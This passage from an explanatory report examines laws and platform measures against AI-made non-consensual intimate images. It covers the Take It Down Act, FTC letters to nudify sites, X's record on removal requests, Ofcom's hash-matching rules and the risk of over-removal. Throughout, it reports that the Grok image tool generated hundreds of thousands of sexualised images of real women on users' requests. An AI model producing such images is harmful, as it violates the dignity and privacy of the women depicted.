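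Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that users moved to other sites instead of stopping. They compare this with what happened after the US Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking in 2018. Two large advertising sites closed, and within months sites outside American jurisdiction had more advertisements and visitors.

Some of the increase probably came from MrDeepFakes, but the paper's figures suggest that most of it didn't. MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts with images or links in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, and Website A alone gained more than five times that. MrDeepFakes may have been busier than average by the end, and people who had only looked at pictures there may have started to post elsewhere, but there seems to have been another cause too.

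The obvious alternative explanation for the increase is that image generators became better and easier to use during 2025, which would raise activity in a section for AI fakes much more than in a section for ordinary amateur pornography. The synthetic control can't remove that effect because none of the ordinary sections experienced it to the same degree. The results are therefore good evidence that the Act did not visibly reduce activity on these sites, but weak evidence for the paper's stronger claims that the Act's passage "caused" an increase.

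The timing also makes the cause hard to identify. On Website A the rise began in March, before the House vote. It may have been a response to the bill's progress, or to the UK Online Safety Act, whose first duties took effect on 16 March. When the researchers moved the starting date back to that day, the deepfake section differed even more from its estimate. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, which makes the weeks just before the vote harder to interpret. On Website B, users choose their own labels, so some of the changes could reflect new labelling habits.

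More important for judging the Act, the data end in September 2025. Platforms' duty to remove images began eight months later, and the first person convicted under the Act was sentenced a year later. During the study, users of these forums knew about a new crime but had hardly seen anyone punished for it. The sites were also unusually hard to regulate. Website A appeared to have no procedure for removing images on request, and many threads on 4chan disappear before a victim can complain.

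Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro have published their data and code, so a second round covering 2026 should be fairly easy. It would be a better test of deterrence, especially with a separate analysis of the weeks after Strahler's sentence. Another reason to think prosecution could work against Grok's users is that nine of them produced a fifth of the cases in the Delft sample. Prosecuting even a few people like them would reach some of the most prolific abusers.

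### Forty-eight hours to remove an image

The second half of the Take It Down Act, which has applied since 19 May 2026, requires platforms to let people request the removal of intimate images posted without their consent. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and any identical copies it knows of. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty and can seek up to $53,088 for each violation.

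The week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 large technology companies, including X, to remind them of it. On the day of the deadline, the FTC opened a website where victims can complain about a platform that ignored a valid request or has no procedure for making one (FTC, 2026). The four members of Congress who had led the Act asked the same day for a briefing on the complaints system and the staff assigned to investigations, according to Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar's *Salazar, Klobuchar, Cruz, Dean Request Information on Implementation* (2026).

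That week the FTC also sent letters warning 12 nudify sites that they appeared to be breaking the Act because they gave victims no way to request removal. This is an odd legal fit, because a site could answer the complaint by adding a request form and continue making the images. Most victims would never use the form, since they rarely know which service made a picture. Still, the letters are a first step towards fining companies that are hard to reach by other means. None of the 12 sites is publicly known to have changed in response, and the FTC is not publicly known to have sued anyone under the Act.

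The FTC staff's letters to nudify sites may matter more for Grok than for the sites themselves. The staff wrote that they had reason to believe each site was a platform covered by the Act. If a service that mainly makes pictures for its customers counts, then grok.com, where users can publish links to what they make, seems to count too. The chairman wrote to 15 companies, including X but not xAI.

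The Act could not have been used this way in January. An FTC commissioner, Mark Meador, told CyberScoop in March that the agency had to wait for formal complaints, which would start in May. Even if the duty had been in force, the Grok account would have made more than 320,000 sexualised images in the 48 hours X had to remove one, at the rate Genevieve Oh measured in early January. The Act's definition of an intimate image also requires nudity or sexual activity, which leaves out most of the bikini pictures.

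The duty can still put some pressure on the developer. X and xAI have the same owner, so each picture Grok posts may create work for X's moderators and a risk of a penalty. Ignoring 100 valid requests could cost X up to $5.3 million. But that pressure depends on victims sending requests and on the FTC bringing a case when X ignores them.

### Reporting a picture to X

X did not act on reports of non-consensual nudity before it had to. In 2024, Qiwei Li of the University of Michigan and colleagues posted 50 AI-made nude images on X, then reported 25 as non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement (*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media (2024)*). X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks.

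The sample is small, but a split of 25 to none shows that X treated the two kinds of report differently. This is probably because American copyright law makes a platform liable if it leaves up material after a proper complaint, while no equivalent federal law then existed for intimate images. The researchers argued that new legislation should give platforms a similar incentive, and the Take It Down Act now does.

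Copyright complaints are a poor substitute for most victims. Heise's *Study*, a German news report on the audit, points out that the copyright belongs to whoever took the photo. A woman can therefore file a complaint over a selfie, but not over a picture her friend took at a wedding. The complaint form also requires a good deal of information about her, and she may not be able to afford a service that files complaints on her behalf.

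In a narrower test in May 2026, the newest so far, Indicator looked for reporting forms on 16 platforms and app stores three times in the week before the deadline. By the deadline, it had found a way to report deepfake nudes on all of them except Apple's App Store. X's app had a menu item for reports under the Take It Down Act, but Bluesky's form was open only to people with an account, and some forms did not mention AI-made images.

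Indicator checked that the forms existed, but not whether anyone acted on the reports. There is no publicly known repeat of the 2024 experiment since the new duty began, so nobody outside X can say whether its removal rate for privacy reports is still close to zero or has risen to nearly 100%. Repeating the experiment would take only 50 more artificial images, the new form and three weeks of waiting, and would be the clearest available measure of whether the Act has changed X's behaviour.

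Until then, removal depends largely on the victim's persistence. She has to learn that the picture exists, find each post, find the right form, and prove who she is. Paid services sometimes buy advertisements that push the official forms down in search results, according to a review that Indicator cites. If the platform does nothing for 48 hours, the FTC advises her to file a complaint with the agency (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The complaint helps the FTC act against the platform but does not itself take the picture down. Victims often find platforms' reporting systems opaque and hostile, according to research that Fontana and colleagues cite.

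Going to the police is harder still. Most victims of these offences never report them, according to *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation (2026)*. This also weakens deterrence, because an offender who expects no complaint has little reason to worry about the maximum sentence.

### Blocking copies of known images

British rules require more than removal on request. In May 2026 Ofcom added hash matching to its codes of practice for certain services, and Ofcom (2026) announced on 9 September that those services should have it in place by the 30th. A service that doesn't use it must show that its other measures are equally effective. The law also now requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report, and Ofcom promised to consult by the end of the year on changing its codes to match.

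Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026) describes the technique as turning a harmful image into a digital fingerprint, or "hash". In a simple version, a program shrinks the picture to a small grid and records whether each square is lighter or darker than its neighbour, which gives 64 ones and zeros. Resizing the picture or saving it at lower quality changes perhaps two or three of these digits, while an unrelated picture differs in about half. The service counts the differences and treats anything below a chosen limit as a copy.

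StopNCII.org, a tool run by the British charity SWGfL, has the best-known list of fingerprints. A victim creates the fingerprint of an image on her own phone or computer, and only the fingerprint leaves the device. Participating services then compare new uploads with the list. Under Ofcom's codes, a service must still judge whether a matching image is illegal.

Registering an image works well for a stolen photo that the same people post again and again. It does little against a picture that Grok has just made, because a victim can't register an image she has never seen. If ten strangers ask Grok to undress her in ten different ways, she has to find and register ten pictures, and each new request can add another.

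Loosening the limit would not solve this, because an edited photo keeps the original's pose and background. A limit loose enough to catch every sexualised version could also match the ordinary photo that the woman posted herself. A filter in the image tool avoids the problem because it can refuse the request before the image is made.

In early results, Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), updated on 26 October, reports that the regulator had contacted 25 services it considered at high risk of carrying such images. Several were adopting StopNCII's system, and several others had blocked British visitors. Ofcom opened investigations into the providers of two unnamed adult services.

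The adoptions are more useful than the blocks, because blocking British visitors stops most people a woman knows from seeing her image, but the image stays up for everyone else. Ofcom gives no numbers or dates for either group, so nobody can yet compare how many images these sites hosted before and after September. SWGfL estimates that more than 369,000 women in the UK experience this kind of abuse each year, which gives a baseline for checking whether the problem shrinks.

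### The risk of removing too much

Deadlines backed by fines also give platforms a reason to delete lawful images. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University told Indicator that the Take It Down Act creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. Platforms can face a large penalty for leaving up an illegal image, but the law protects them from liability if they remove a lawful one in good faith.

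Platforms have a strong incentive to remove a picture even when the report looks doubtful. If the FTC always sought the full $53,088, keeping a picture with a 1% chance of being non-consensual would cost the platform about $530 on average, far more than a single post is worth to it. The actual expected cost is much lower because the FTC has not yet sued anyone, but that would change after the first large fine. CyberScoop quotes an expert who expects platforms to take down "anything that comes down the complaint line".

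Pfefferkorn worries most about false reports targeting trans people, sex workers who have consented to their own images, and political speech that the administration dislikes. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the law for himself. She also expects uneven enforcement, with few consequences for platforms close to the administration, especially X. If she is right, the law could leave Grok's victims without help on X and push smaller platforms to delete too much.

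As with India's two-hour limit, the objection is weaker when the person shown in the picture reports it herself. Wrongful removals in those cases are usually mistakes about identity or consent. The objection is stronger when someone else reports the picture. Tech Policy Press adds that abusive requests could damage the Act's credibility, and recommends that companies use the data they collect to make fewer mistakes.

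Public data can't be used to check either fear, because the Act does not require platforms to report what they do with requests, as Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* explains. Companies already publish such figures for copyright complaints. It would help greatly to know how many requests each platform received, how many it granted within 48 hours, how many it refused, and how many removed images it later restored. A high refusal rate would support the victims' complaint, and a high restoration rate would support Pfefferkorn's.
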